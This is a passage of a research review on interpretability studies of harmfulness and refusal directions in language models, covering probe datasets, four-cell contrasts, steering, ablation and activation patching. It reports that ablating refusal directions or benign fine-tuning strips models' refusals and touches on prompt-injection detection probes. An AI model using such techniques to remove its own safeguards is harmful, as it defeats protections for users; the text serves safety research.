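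In a plot of the activations along their main axes of variation, the cleaned prompts were close to the harmful ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that structure influences the representations more than meaning does. This may be true of the largest differences between prompts, but harmfulness could still be represented along an axis with less variation. Such a plot would leave out that axis, but a probe with suitable training data could find it.

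Adding an instruction to the prompt can also change what a probe finds. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's prompt, telling the model to classify the prompt, and read the activation at the end of the instruction. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On collections the probe was not trained on, the instruction raised the AUC by up to about 4 points on average. In two of the three models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain did not depend on mentioning harm. David and Fomin therefore don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness.

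### Training on harder contrasts

One remedy is to train on many collections, so that no single style marks a prompt as harmful. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 collections of harmless prompts, harmful requests and other attacks, and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the test prompts came from the training collections. This drop is much smaller than in Wang and colleagues' tests, but they measured accuracy, which, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold. A probe that scores a whole new collection too low can have low accuracy and still rank the prompts well. Fomin also found that a classifier could identify a prompt's collection from its activations 89% of the time, so probes could still rely on differences between collections. Several standard methods for reducing this reliance failed to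 close the gap between the two AUCs.

In a secondary experiment in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) followed up Wang and colleagues' result by comparing probes with classifiers that see only the text. Tsatsos trained the probes on matched prompts from both halves of XSTest, using four base models (models without chat training). Each test used a type of question that the probe had not seen, along with its unsafe contrasts. The probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. This is the best evidence here that activations contain information about harm beyond the choice of words.

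The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, which has both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes' AUCs were 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sound harmful, and at most 3% of a sample from Alpaca. A test with only Alpaca as the harmless set would have made them look nearly free of false alarms. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) has this weakness, because it tests probes on HarmBench and uses school maths problems as the harmless prompts.

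Tsatsos didn't train a probe on an unmatched pool for comparison, so these results can't show that matched prompts generalise better. A rough comparison is possible with *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, in which Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on unmatched prompts, using AdvBench and HarmBench for the harmful ones and Dolly and Alpaca for the harmless ones. When they tested the probes on harmful prompts from new sources and OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming, the AUCs were 0.67 to 0.93, no worse than Tsatsos's with matched training. The two studies used different models and harmful prompts, so this is weak evidence either way.

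*The Illusion of Intent* reports a pilot study in which training on pairs with shared vocabulary helped on other pairs of that kind. It also reports that the AUC of standard probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when telltale words were removed. A probe with no information would score 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked nearly all the harmless prompts above the harmful ones. The activations therefore still separated the two groups, but in the opposite direction to the one the probe had learned, although the paper treats the result as a collapse.

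The cleanest comparison of training sets comes from work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) keeps the classifier fixed and adds two kinds of harmless example to its training data. A "clean twin" is the same point in the same conversation without the injection, and a "look-alike" has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. The table gives median false-alarm rates across six models for new tasks in familiar applications.

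| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| Standard and clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Standard and look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Standard and both | 16% | 9% |

Clean twins did little to stop the probe from reacting to formatting, because they contain none of it. This suggests that a probe for harmful requests might still use sentence form if the contrast prompts are matched only on topic, or topic if they are matched only on sentence form. In applications the probe had not seen, the full set of additions kept false alarms low, but the probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, down from 89%. It ranked attacks above clean twins about as well as before (0.91 to 0.92), so part of the reduction in false alarms came from lower scores overall.

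### Reading the same contrast at another token

Even a probe with ideal training data would show only that the activations contain information about harmfulness, which the model might not use. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, which made many of the 138 resulting versions refuse less. One complied with 92% of harmful requests. But the original probes, applied at the last token of the request, still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in every version, with an AUC of at least 0.9987.

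The result depends on which tokens the researcher reads activations from. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared two methods at the same layer. One takes the maximum over the tokens of the request, and the other uses a single token after it. The two harm directions were 73 degrees apart.

Cao and colleagues also trained probes on the same prompts at two tokens. Before any fine-tuning, the probe at the last token of the chat template flagged 97% to 99% of harmful prompts from new sources, but also 47% to 83% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in OR-Bench. The probe at the last token of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful prompts and 1% to 6% of the harmless ones. Models tend to refuse these OR-Bench prompts, so Cao and colleagues suggest, in line with Zhao and colleagues, that the template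 token has more to do with the model's inclination to refuse and the request token with the prompt's content.

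## Does the contrast isolate harm, refusal or one kind of refusal?

Cao and colleagues' training prompts alone couldn't show which of the two probes had more to do with harm and which with refusal. In the usual comparison, the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so anything that separates the two sets could depend on either harm or refusal. To tell them apart, researchers need harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

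### The four cells

Sorting prompts by both label and behaviour gives four groups. Researchers can subtract one group's average activation from another's, and their choice of groups determines whether the label, the behaviour or neither stays fixed.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful − answered harmless | Neither | Label and behaviour |
| Refused harmful − refused harmless | Behaviour | Label |
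| Answered harmful − answered harmless | Behaviour | Label |
| Refused harmful − answered harmful | Label | Behaviour |
| Refused harmless − answered harmless | Label | Behaviour |
| Answered harmful − refused harmless | Neither | Label and behaviour, in opposite directions |

The top row is the standard contrast. It is also the sum of two of the others:

refused harmful − answered harmless = (refused harmful − refused harmless) + (refused harmless − answered harmless)

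The first bracket changes only the label, and the second only the behaviour. If harm always adds a vector *h* to the activation and refusal always adds a vector *f*, the standard contrast is *h* + *f*, and both comparisons that keep the label fixed give *f*.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measures all four cells in Gemma-2-9B, at a template token just before the reply. The two comparisons that keep the label fixed had a cosine of 0.28 with each other, but it would be 1 if refusal always added the same vector. Sampling error explains only a small part of this shortfall, because repeated estimates of each comparison agreed well (cosines of 0.86 and 0.77).

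This is probably because the model's own responses determine which prompts count as refused and which as answered. The harmful prompts it answers are probably milder or contain harm it failed to detect, and the harmless prompts it refuses probably sound dangerous. Comparing prompts with the same harm label therefore doesn't hold constant the model's estimate of how harmful each one is.

The researchers also compared the standard contrast with the difference between refused and answered harmless prompts, and found a cosine of about 0.10. If *h* and *f* were perpendicular, this would make *h* about ten times as long as *f*. The researchers conclude that the standard contrast, which gives the vector most papers call a refusal direction, captures the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and not refusal in general.

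The cosine rose to 0.39 when the standard contrast came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe questions share alarming vocabulary. We would expect this rise if large differences in topic and wording make the refusal component look small in an unmatched contrast. But the estimates varied a good deal between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.11.

### Harm at one token, behaviour at another

Zhao and colleagues used the two unusual cells, answered harmful and refused harmless prompts, to test how a model groups prompts. In each layer, they found the centre of the activations for refused harmful prompts and the centre for answered harmless ones, then checked which centre the prompts in the unusual cells were closer to. Answered harmful prompts should be closer to the refused harmful centre if activations group by harm, and to the answered harmless centre if they group by behaviour.

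They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. They chose these tokens because models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens that follow the request, which suggested that models form the refusal at those template tokens.

| Token | Answered harmful prompts are closer to | Refused harmless prompts are closer to | Apparent grouping |
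|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | Refused harmful | Answered harmless | By harm |
| Last token of the whole prompt | Answered harmless | Refused harmful | By behaviour |

They also looked at neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the request showed the grouping by harm in all their models.

Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own reading of the bottom row. The activations at the end of the prompt might still be grouped by harm if the model had misclassified the unusual prompts, answering some harmful requests because it classified them as harmless. The grouping at the earlier token makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the model would have to classify harm correctly at one token and incorrectly a few tokens later.

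The Gemma measurements don't fit the bottom row well either. In Gemma, the vector from answered harmless to refused harmless prompts is almost perpendicular to the vector from answered harmless to refused harmful prompts (cosine 0.10). At that angle, the average refused harmless prompt could be closer to the refused harmful average than to the answered harmless average only if the first vector were more than five times as long as the second, which seems unlikely. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the grouping by behaviour may hold in some models and not in others.

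Zhao and colleagues then computed two directions by subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one. They took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and the refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine of only about 0.1. This doesn't show by itself that they represent different things, because a model can represent the same property differently at different tokens. Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions, for example, had a cosine of only 0.29 although both came from harmful and harmless labels. The subtraction also doesn't separate harm from refusal, because the harmful prompts in the clusters were all refused and the harmless ones were all answered. The evidence for naming one direction harmfulness and the other refusal is how answered harmful prompts and refused harmless prompts cluster, and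 what happens when researchers steer with each direction.

### A confound in the last word

The last token of the request is a risky place to measure harm, because the activation there also contains information about that token. If harmful prompts tend to end in a word and harmless ones in a full stop, subtracting one group's average activation from the other's can give a direction that mostly separates words from full stops.

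In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in models with about a billion parameters. They took models from 75 pretraining runs (25 datasets with three random seeds each) and gave them all the same safety training. Following Zhao and colleagues, they computed a harm direction at the last token of the instruction and measured how far other prompts lay along it.

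They then calculated the share of the variation in scores between prompts that the final token explained. This share is 1 if prompts with the same final token always have the same score, and 0 if the average score is the same for every final token. It was between 0.97 and 0.99 in 71 of the 75 runs. Of the instructions used to compute the direction, 84% of the harmful ones and 19% of the harmless ones ended in a word.

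Unique final tokens can't be the main reason the share is this high. Many prompts with such tokens could trivially produce a high share, but the same prompts gave a share of only 0.03 to 0.05 in the other four runs. Chang and colleagues don't know what the direction measures in those four runs.

The direction still contained something besides the final token. When Chang and colleagues removed the average score for each final token, the remaining scores had a correlation of 0.74 between models pretrained separately on the same data, in 21 of the 25 datasets. Their refusal directions gave similar correlations, from 0.73 to 0.80. The remaining scores could reflect harm or another property that differs between the two sets of instructions.

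The clustering result could have the same weakness, though these models are much smaller than the ones Zhao and colleagues studied and the prompts may have had different endings. If the answered harmful prompts came from the same sort of collection as the refused harmful ones, they may have ended the same way, and this alone could have brought them together at the last token of the request. The last token of the whole prompt is always the same template token, so using it avoids the direct form of this problem. Ending every request with the same punctuation mark would do the same for the last token of the request.

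### The reply inversion test

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two directions should produce different words. They put the request inside a question: "User wants to make a cake. Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. The correct answer for a harmful request is then an agreeable word, while the correct answer for a harmless one is a word that the model might also use to refuse.

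| Request in the question | Without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The results for the harmfulness direction are good evidence that it affects how the model judges the request. If the direction only made refusal words more likely, adding it to the cake question would have left the answer at "No". Instead, the answer changed to "Certainly", even though adding the same direction to an ordinary request makes the model refuse. It is also hard to see how a direction that only separated words from full stops would change the answer in this way.

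The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues argue that it does not change the model's judgment of harm, because the answer about the cake remains "No". But a direction that pushed the model towards "No" would give the same result whether or not it also changed the judgment. The bomb question suggests such a push, since adding the direction changes a correct "Certainly" to an incorrect "No".

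In an online discussion of Zhao and colleagues' results, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal. The reader argued that a model that refused would decline to answer, so the test might show that the refusal direction doesn't control refusal. One of the researchers replied that the name describes what the direction does, and that it may work in a shallow way, by bringing out words the model learned to use when refusing. The researcher also expected mixed results if the question didn't specify the two answers, with the model sometimes declining and sometimes saying something like "No".

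The test therefore separates a judgment of harm from a tendency to say "No", but it doesn't separate that tendency from the act of declining. *HARC* (2026) also reports that models encode harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and it introduces a training method that ties the two more closely together.

### Eleven kinds of refusal and one harmless pool

A contrast can also leave unclear which kind of refusal it isolates. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across categories of harm than refusal directions did. But all the refusals they studied were responses to requests that were harmful or sounded harmful, and models also refuse requests they can't carry out or interpret.

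*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of prompts that a model should not simply answer. They include hate speech, help with crimes, questions that treat the model as a person, requests that need abilities it lacks, and requests with missing information. For each set, the researchers subtracted the average activation on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts in the set. For ten sets, the harmless prompts came from a single pool from the WildGuardMix dataset. The eleventh used safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest.

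In Gemma, the cosine similarities between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, which the researchers take as evidence that different kinds of refusal have different directions. The directions for hate speech and crime were close together, at 0.92, and those for XSTest and incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06.

Using a shared pool has a real advantage. If every direction has the same average subtracted from it, differences between the directions must come from the refused prompts. But the shared pool can also make the directions look more similar than they are. Suppose that the averages for hate speech, incomplete requests and the harmless pool each lie one unit from the origin, along three perpendicular axes:

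hate speech − pool = (1, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, −1)

incomplete − pool = (0, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1)

The two kinds of refused prompt have nothing in common in this example, but the cosine between the differences is 0.5 because both are measured from the same pool. The cosine would be 0.8 if the pool were two units from the origin, and 0 if each kind had its own, unrelated pool. A cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 could therefore mean that the two kinds partly share a refusal mechanism, or only that both sets of prompts differ from WildGuardMix.

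The published cosines give some reason to suspect the second. Four of the directions, all based on prompts from the CoCoNot dataset, concern requests that the model can't carry out or that lack information. The table shows each other direction's average cosine with these four, calculated from the published values.

| Direction | Source of refused prompts | Source of harmless prompts | Average cosine with the four |
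|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |
| General safety | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| Hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, unqualified advice | SorryBench | WildGuardMix | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| CoCoNot safety | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |

The cosine is highest when both sources match those of the four directions, and lowest when neither does. The general safety direction uses the same harmless pool as the four directions, but its refused prompts also come from WildGuardMix, so anything peculiar to that dataset should mostly cancel out. All the rows concern broadly the same kind of refusal, so the dataset could plausibly explain the differences between them.

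The kind of refusal matters as well as the dataset. The researchers point out that the directions don't simply group by dataset, since the CoCoNot safety direction is closer to the SorryBench directions (0.81 to 0.89) than to the other CoCoNot ones (0.55 to 0.72). They also labelled the subject of each refused prompt and found that every kind of refusal covered many subjects, so subject alone is an unlikely explanation.

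The same concern applies to any study that compares many categories with one pool. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, for example, uses Alpaca prompts as the harmless side for every subcategory of harm, so two kinds of harm could have similar directions partly because both differ from Alpaca in the same ways.

### Similar behaviour from different directions

Although the 11 directions differed in angle, steering along any of them had much the same effect. The researchers tested this on 200 prompts, 50 from each of the four cells. Whichever direction they added, at the strength used for their main results, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. They describe refusal as a single control knob that all the directions turn.

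When a model refuses nearly everything, however, there is little room for the directions to differ. At about a third of the steering strength that produces this result, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 38% for three of the non-safety directions to 82% for unqualified advice. The researchers acknowledge that the results converge at high strength but remain distinguishable at moderate strengths. The single knob is therefore a fair description of the effect of strong steering, but the directions don't all increase refusal at the same rate.

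The directions also affected how the model refused. When a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests was asked about stealing money from an old lady, it replied that it couldn't understand. In Gemma, steering along two of the non-safety directions produced only refusals that mentioned the model's own limitations. The effect was less consistent in the other two models. When Llama was steered along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, it most often gave safety as its reason, in 48% of cases.

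To check that these differences came from the kind of refusal and not the topic, the researchers had a language model rewrite the refused prompts so that each kept its subject but invited another kind of refusal. Steering with a direction based on safety prompts rewritten as capability requests raised the number of refusals that cited capability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the five other rewritings increased the intended kind of refusal by only 4 to 7 responses, and two did not increase it. But the researchers compared these results only with the unsteered model. Steering with directions from the original prompts too would have shown how much of the change came from the rewriting.

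The effects of ablation varied more across kinds of refusal than those of steering. The researchers removed one direction based on safety refusals and tested Gemma on previously refused prompts of each kind. It still refused 34% to 45% of the non-safety requests, but only 0% to 15% of the safety-related ones. So more than half of the non-safety refusals depended on something in the safety direction, and the rest seem to depend on something else.

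The researchers put the remaining refusal on non-safety requests at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 across their three models, but this range fits Gemma best, and the other two had values as low as 0.11. Those two models also received prompts chosen for Gemma's behaviour, so there is no record of how many they refused before the ablation. Llama still refused 43% of the CoCoNot safety prompts, about the same rate as for some non-safety kinds, so its results don't show a clear split between safety and non-safety requests.

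The result also depends on which safety direction the researchers remove. In another test, they compared two directions that were based on WildGuardMix prompts but selected in different ways. Removing one eliminated 2% of Gemma's refusals, and removing the other eliminated 76%. Refusals that remain after a safety direction is removed may come from another mechanism, or the direction may have been a poor estimate of the first mechanism. Researchers also can't infer the number of mechanisms from the angles between directions, because different directions may act through the same components.

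### A separate control for every refusal

Son and colleagues avoided the shared pool by giving each refused prompt its own control, in matched groups of four. The control replaces the problematic target, such as a fictional person the model can't know about, with an ordinary one. They averaged the difference between each refused prompt and its control for each kind of refusal, then compared the two averages.

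In terms of the four cells, the safety difference is the standard contrast with topic and wording closely matched, but it still changes harm and behaviour together. The knowledge difference compares a refused harmless prompt with an answered harmless one, so it changes behaviour without changing harm. If the two differences point in similar directions, much of the safety difference is probably related to refusing rather than to harm.

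The cosine between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 across three chat models and a version of each with extra refusal training. For the original Gemma-2-9B it was 0.71. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a cosine of about 0.10 for the same model and nominally the same two comparisons, so the choice of prompts probably has a large effect. Harmless prompts that a model refuses by mistake are often borderline cases, while Son and colleagues' fictional people give the model a clear reason not to answer. Son and colleagues also matched topics, which may have removed differences that would have lowered the cosine.

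But the cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 may be on the high side, because Son and colleagues reported it at the layer where it was highest. Both subtractions also compare a strange or sensitive target with an ordinary one, so the differences may share whatever separates unusual targets from ordinary ones.

The prompt selection also favours clear cases, since requiring all six models to behave as intended reduced 269 groups to 213. The safety half of the data therefore contains no harmful prompts that the models answered and no harmless prompts that they refused, so the harm label always matches the models' behaviour.

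Son and colleagues conclude that shared sentence templates do not explain the similarity between the two kinds of refused prompt, but their test does not rule this out. They reasoned that if templates alone were responsible, the two kinds of control should be at least as similar to each other as the refused prompts are. The controls were more similar in every model (0.94 compared with 0.90 in Llama), which is what the template explanation predicts. The flaw has a limited effect, because subtracting each prompt's own control should already remove most of the template's contribution.

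### A second number that adds nothing

Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each difference lies along a direction common to both, which sounds like further evidence that the two are similar. It follows from the cosine, however. They first scale the two differences to length 1, which gives vectors *a* and *b* with cosine *c*. The common direction points halfway between them, along *a* + *b*, a vector of length √(2 + 2*c*). The projection of *a* onto it is

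*a* · (*a* + *b*) / √(2 + 2*c*) = (1 + *c*) / √(2 + 2*c*) = √((1 + *c*)/2)

The projection of *b* is the same. The formula gives 0.92 for the lowest cosine, 0.699, and 0.95 for the highest, 0.794. The remainder of each vector has length √((1 − *c*)/2), which gives the reported 0.32 to 0.39. Two perpendicular vectors would each have a projection of 0.71, so a projection of 0.92 does not by itself mean that the two kinds of refusal are almost the same.

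The two remainders also have to be exact opposites, since the common direction lies halfway between *a* and *b*. Son and colleagues took the remainder for knowledge refusals in the final layer and measured the knowledge and safety differences along it. In that layer, the knowledge difference had to be positive and the safety difference negative, whatever the model was doing. It is more informative that both stayed near zero until the last few layers, and that they separated similarly late when the remainder came from other layers. Son and colleagues suggest that a model computes whether to refuse before it computes the reason.

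### Transfer in one direction

The cosine between the two differences is symmetric, so it can't show whether one kind of refusal predicts the other better than the reverse. To test this, Son and colleagues trained probes to separate refused prompts from their controls for one kind of refusal and tested them on the other, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Training prompts | Test prompts | Accuracy |
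|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Safety | Safety | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Safety | Knowledge | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| Knowledge | Safety | 0.58 to 0.63 |

The gap between the last two rows was at least 0.22 in every model. It also appeared in two newer models and in a matched set based on XSTest. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals rely more on something specific to knowledge refusals.

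Another possibility is that the knowledge difference is longer than the safety difference. Suppose all the controls are at zero, the knowledge refusals are 10 units away, the safety refusals are 5 units away, and the cosine between the two differences is 0.75. A probe trained on knowledge refusals has its threshold halfway, at 5. The safety refusals reach only 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 along its direction, so it misses them all and has an accuracy of 50%. A probe trained on safety refusals has its threshold at 2.5. The knowledge refusals reach 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 along its direction, so it detects them all.

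The transfer is completely one-sided in this example, although the shared part makes up the same proportion of the length for both kinds of refusal. A longer knowledge difference would also help explain why probes separate knowledge refusals from their controls more accurately. A threshold-independent measure, such as the AUC, would show whether the knowledge probes rank the safety prompts incorrectly or only misplace the boundary.

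Alternatively, the knowledge probes may have learned to recognise fictional or unverifiable targets. Such probes would work very well on knowledge refusals and hardly at all on safety refusals, whose targets are real. The one-sided transfer would then result from how the researchers wrote the prompts rather than from how the model organises refusal.

### One prompt, two reasoning traces

All of these comparisons use different prompts for the refused and answered cases, so something about the request always changes. With reasoning models, the same prompt can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in another, because the sampled chain of thought varies. The label, topic and wording of the request then stay the same, which comes close to Lipton's ideal of comparing an instance with itself.

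Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and five final replies from each trace. They scored every reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If one of a prompt's traces always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.5 across the two traces and 0 within each. In all four models they tested, scores varied less among replies from the same trace than among all replies to the same prompt, so the refusal wasn't settled before the reasoning began.

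They then took prompts whose outcome depended almost entirely on the reasoning trace, cut the trace off after each sentence, and let the model continue. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the outcome often depended on the first sentence. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with explicit safety training, the outcome settled more gradually.

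This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies about why a model refused a particular prompt rather than answering it. But it covers only prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. A request that the model always refuses has no complying trace to compare with, and the model probably always refuses clear-cut requests like the one about the bomb.

To find a refusal direction in the activations, Yamaguchi and colleagues returned to comparing different prompts. They subtracted the average activation for prompts that the models consistently answered from the average for prompts that the models consistently refused. They computed two versions of the direction, one averaged over template tokens at the end of the prompt and the other over all the reasoning tokens. Sorting prompts by behaviour doesn't keep harm fixed, because the consistently refused prompts are probably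 more harmful on the whole. Ablating the direction also made the models worse at harmless reasoning tasks, which suggests that it contained more than refusal.

Subtracting the average activation over complying traces from the average over refusing traces for the same prompt could give a better contrast for such a direction. But the text of the traces would still differ. A refusing trace may say that the request is illegal, and a complying one may list steps, so an average over the whole trace would partly reflect what the model had already written. Activations at the end of the prompt wouldn't help, because they are identical for both traces. It would be better to use the earliest tokens at which the traces diverge, since the model has written little by then that could account for the difference.

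## How does the patching partner change which components seem to cause refusal?

Subtracting averages shows that activations differ between refused and answered prompts, but not which parts of the model produce the difference. To find those parts, researchers usually use activation patching, which exchanges activations between the run on a refused request and a second run, its partner. The choice of partner affects which components seem to cause refusal.

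### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of the model. For the bomb and pie requests, these are the bomb run that supplies the activations, an ordinary pie run, and a pie run with one component's activation copied in from the bomb run. To measure how far this moves the model towards refusal, researchers usually calculate a normalised effect:

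effect = (patched score − pie score) / (bomb score − pie score)

Suppose the score, "Sorry" minus "Sure", is 6 for the bomb request and −4 for the pie request, a gap of 10. If the patch raises the pie run's score to 1, a rise of 5, the effect is 5/10, or 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means the pie run now scores like the bomb run.

The partner's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the partner is a harmless question that the model nearly refuses, with a score of 4, then a patch that raises the score to 5 also has an effect of 0.5, even though it moves the score by one point instead of five. If the partner is a request about landmines, the denominator is close to zero, so the result means very little.

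### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda use the term "denoising" for copying an activation from the bomb run into the pie run, which tests whether the activation is sufficient for refusal. "Noising" copies from the pie run into the bomb run and tests whether the activation is necessary. For noising, the two runs swap places in the formula, so an effect of 1 means that the bomb run now scores like the pie run. The names come from calling the run with the behaviour "clean" and its partner "corrupted", which is confusing for refusal because the bomb request is then the clean one.

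Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric, and they use two small circuits to show why. In both, components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. In the AND circuit, C causes a refusal if A and B are both active. In the OR circuit, either one is enough. Suppose A and B are both active in the refused run and both inactive in its partner.

| Component patched | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
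|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal stops | No change | No change | Refusal starts |
| B | Refusal stops | No change | No change | Refusal starts |
| C | Refusal stops | Refusal starts | Refusal stops | Refusal starts |

Denoising A in the AND circuit does nothing because B is still inactive. Noising A in the OR circuit does nothing because B is still active. A researcher who patches one component at a time and in only one direction can therefore miss two of the three components. Patching C has an effect every time because its saved activation already reflects A and B. For the same reason, denoising a late component can restore a behaviour without showing where it came from.

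The partner can also change these results. Suppose component A responds to a dangerous object, component B responds to a request for instructions, and the model refuses only when both are active. If the partner for the bomb request is "Pies are baked dishes", the AND columns of the table apply. If it is "Bombs are explosive devices", A is active in both runs, so patching A does nothing in either direction, while patching B changes whether the model refuses in both directions. If it is "Tell me how to make a pie", B is active in both runs, so only patching A has an effect. A close partner gives a simple result here because it holds one component constant, and a researcher could easily mistake the other component for the whole mechanism.

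A closer partner doesn't help with the OR circuit, where A alone is enough to cause refusal. If A is active in the partner, the model refuses that prompt too, so there is no difference to explain. The researcher would have to start from a different refused request that activates only A. Noising A would then stop the refusal.

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, components in real models that depend on each other in sequence behave like AND gates, and backup components behave like OR gates. A backup is normally idle and takes over when another component fails, but it usually compensates only in part. In one study they cite, backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so noising still revealed about 30% of the original component's contribution.

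### What an altered prompt traces

Heimersheim and Nanda use a single example to show how much patching results depend on the partner. The prompt begins "John and Mary went to the store" and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They list several ways to change the names, and each makes patching trace something different.

| Change | Names in the altered prompt | What patching traces |
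|---|---|---|
| Replace a name but keep the structure | John and Alice … John | Where the model represents the names |
| Make Mary the giver | John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| Swap the two names throughout | Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position |
| Bring in a third name | John and Mary … Alice | Features of this kind of sentence, such as the repeated name |
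| Replace every name | Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant components |

A component that only tracks the position of the indirect object would stand out when Mary becomes the giver, but not when the names are swapped throughout the prompt. Both experiments use the same original prompt, and the model gives the same answer to it.

Patching between the bomb request and a request about pie finds components that respond to the difference between the two objects. A question about when bombs were invented keeps the object the same and changes what the user wants to know. Patching with either one will miss components that do the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that deal with the person, but not those that establish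 that the answer is a country.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt while exploring, because small changes help narrow down what each component does. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Confirming a circuit for refusing harmful requests would therefore take more than prompt pairs that contrast weapons with foods.

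### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers can avoid choosing a partner prompt by replacing an activation with zeros or an average, but the component's effect is then measured against that value instead. Suppose a component raises the score of "Sorry" relative to "Sure" by 2 points on every chat prompt, and by 4 more if the prompt is harmful. It then contributes 6 points on the bomb prompt.

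| Replacement value | Contribution after replacement | Drop in the refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Its output on the pie request | 2 | 4 |
| Its mean over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts | 4 | 2 |
| Its mean over harmful prompts | 6 | 0 |

All four drops are correct for this invented component. Replacing its output with zero removes everything it does, including what it does on harmless prompts. Replacing it with the output from the pie request removes only what depends on harm. Replacing it with the mean over harmful prompts removes only what distinguishes the bomb request from other harmful requests, which here is nothing. In a real model, zeros can also put later layers into states that don't normally occur, so part of the drop may be due to that disruption.

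Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined what such choices do to the scores of published circuits. A circuit's faithfulness score measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, usually after the researcher has replaced everything outside it. Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into such a test:

- how finely to divide the model
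- whether to replace whole components or single connections
- which value to use as a replacement
- which token positions to include
- whether to remove the behaviour from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it

Researchers compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices about how to test a circuit. When they varied these choices for three known circuits, none of them for refusal, seemingly minor changes often changed the scores significantly. They concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it. One of the three circuits completes sentences about people such as John and Mary. If the replacement activations come from the same sentences with other names, they still contain the sentence structure, so the circuit can score well without processing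 any grammar. A high score also doesn't rule out that a different circuit would have scored just as well.

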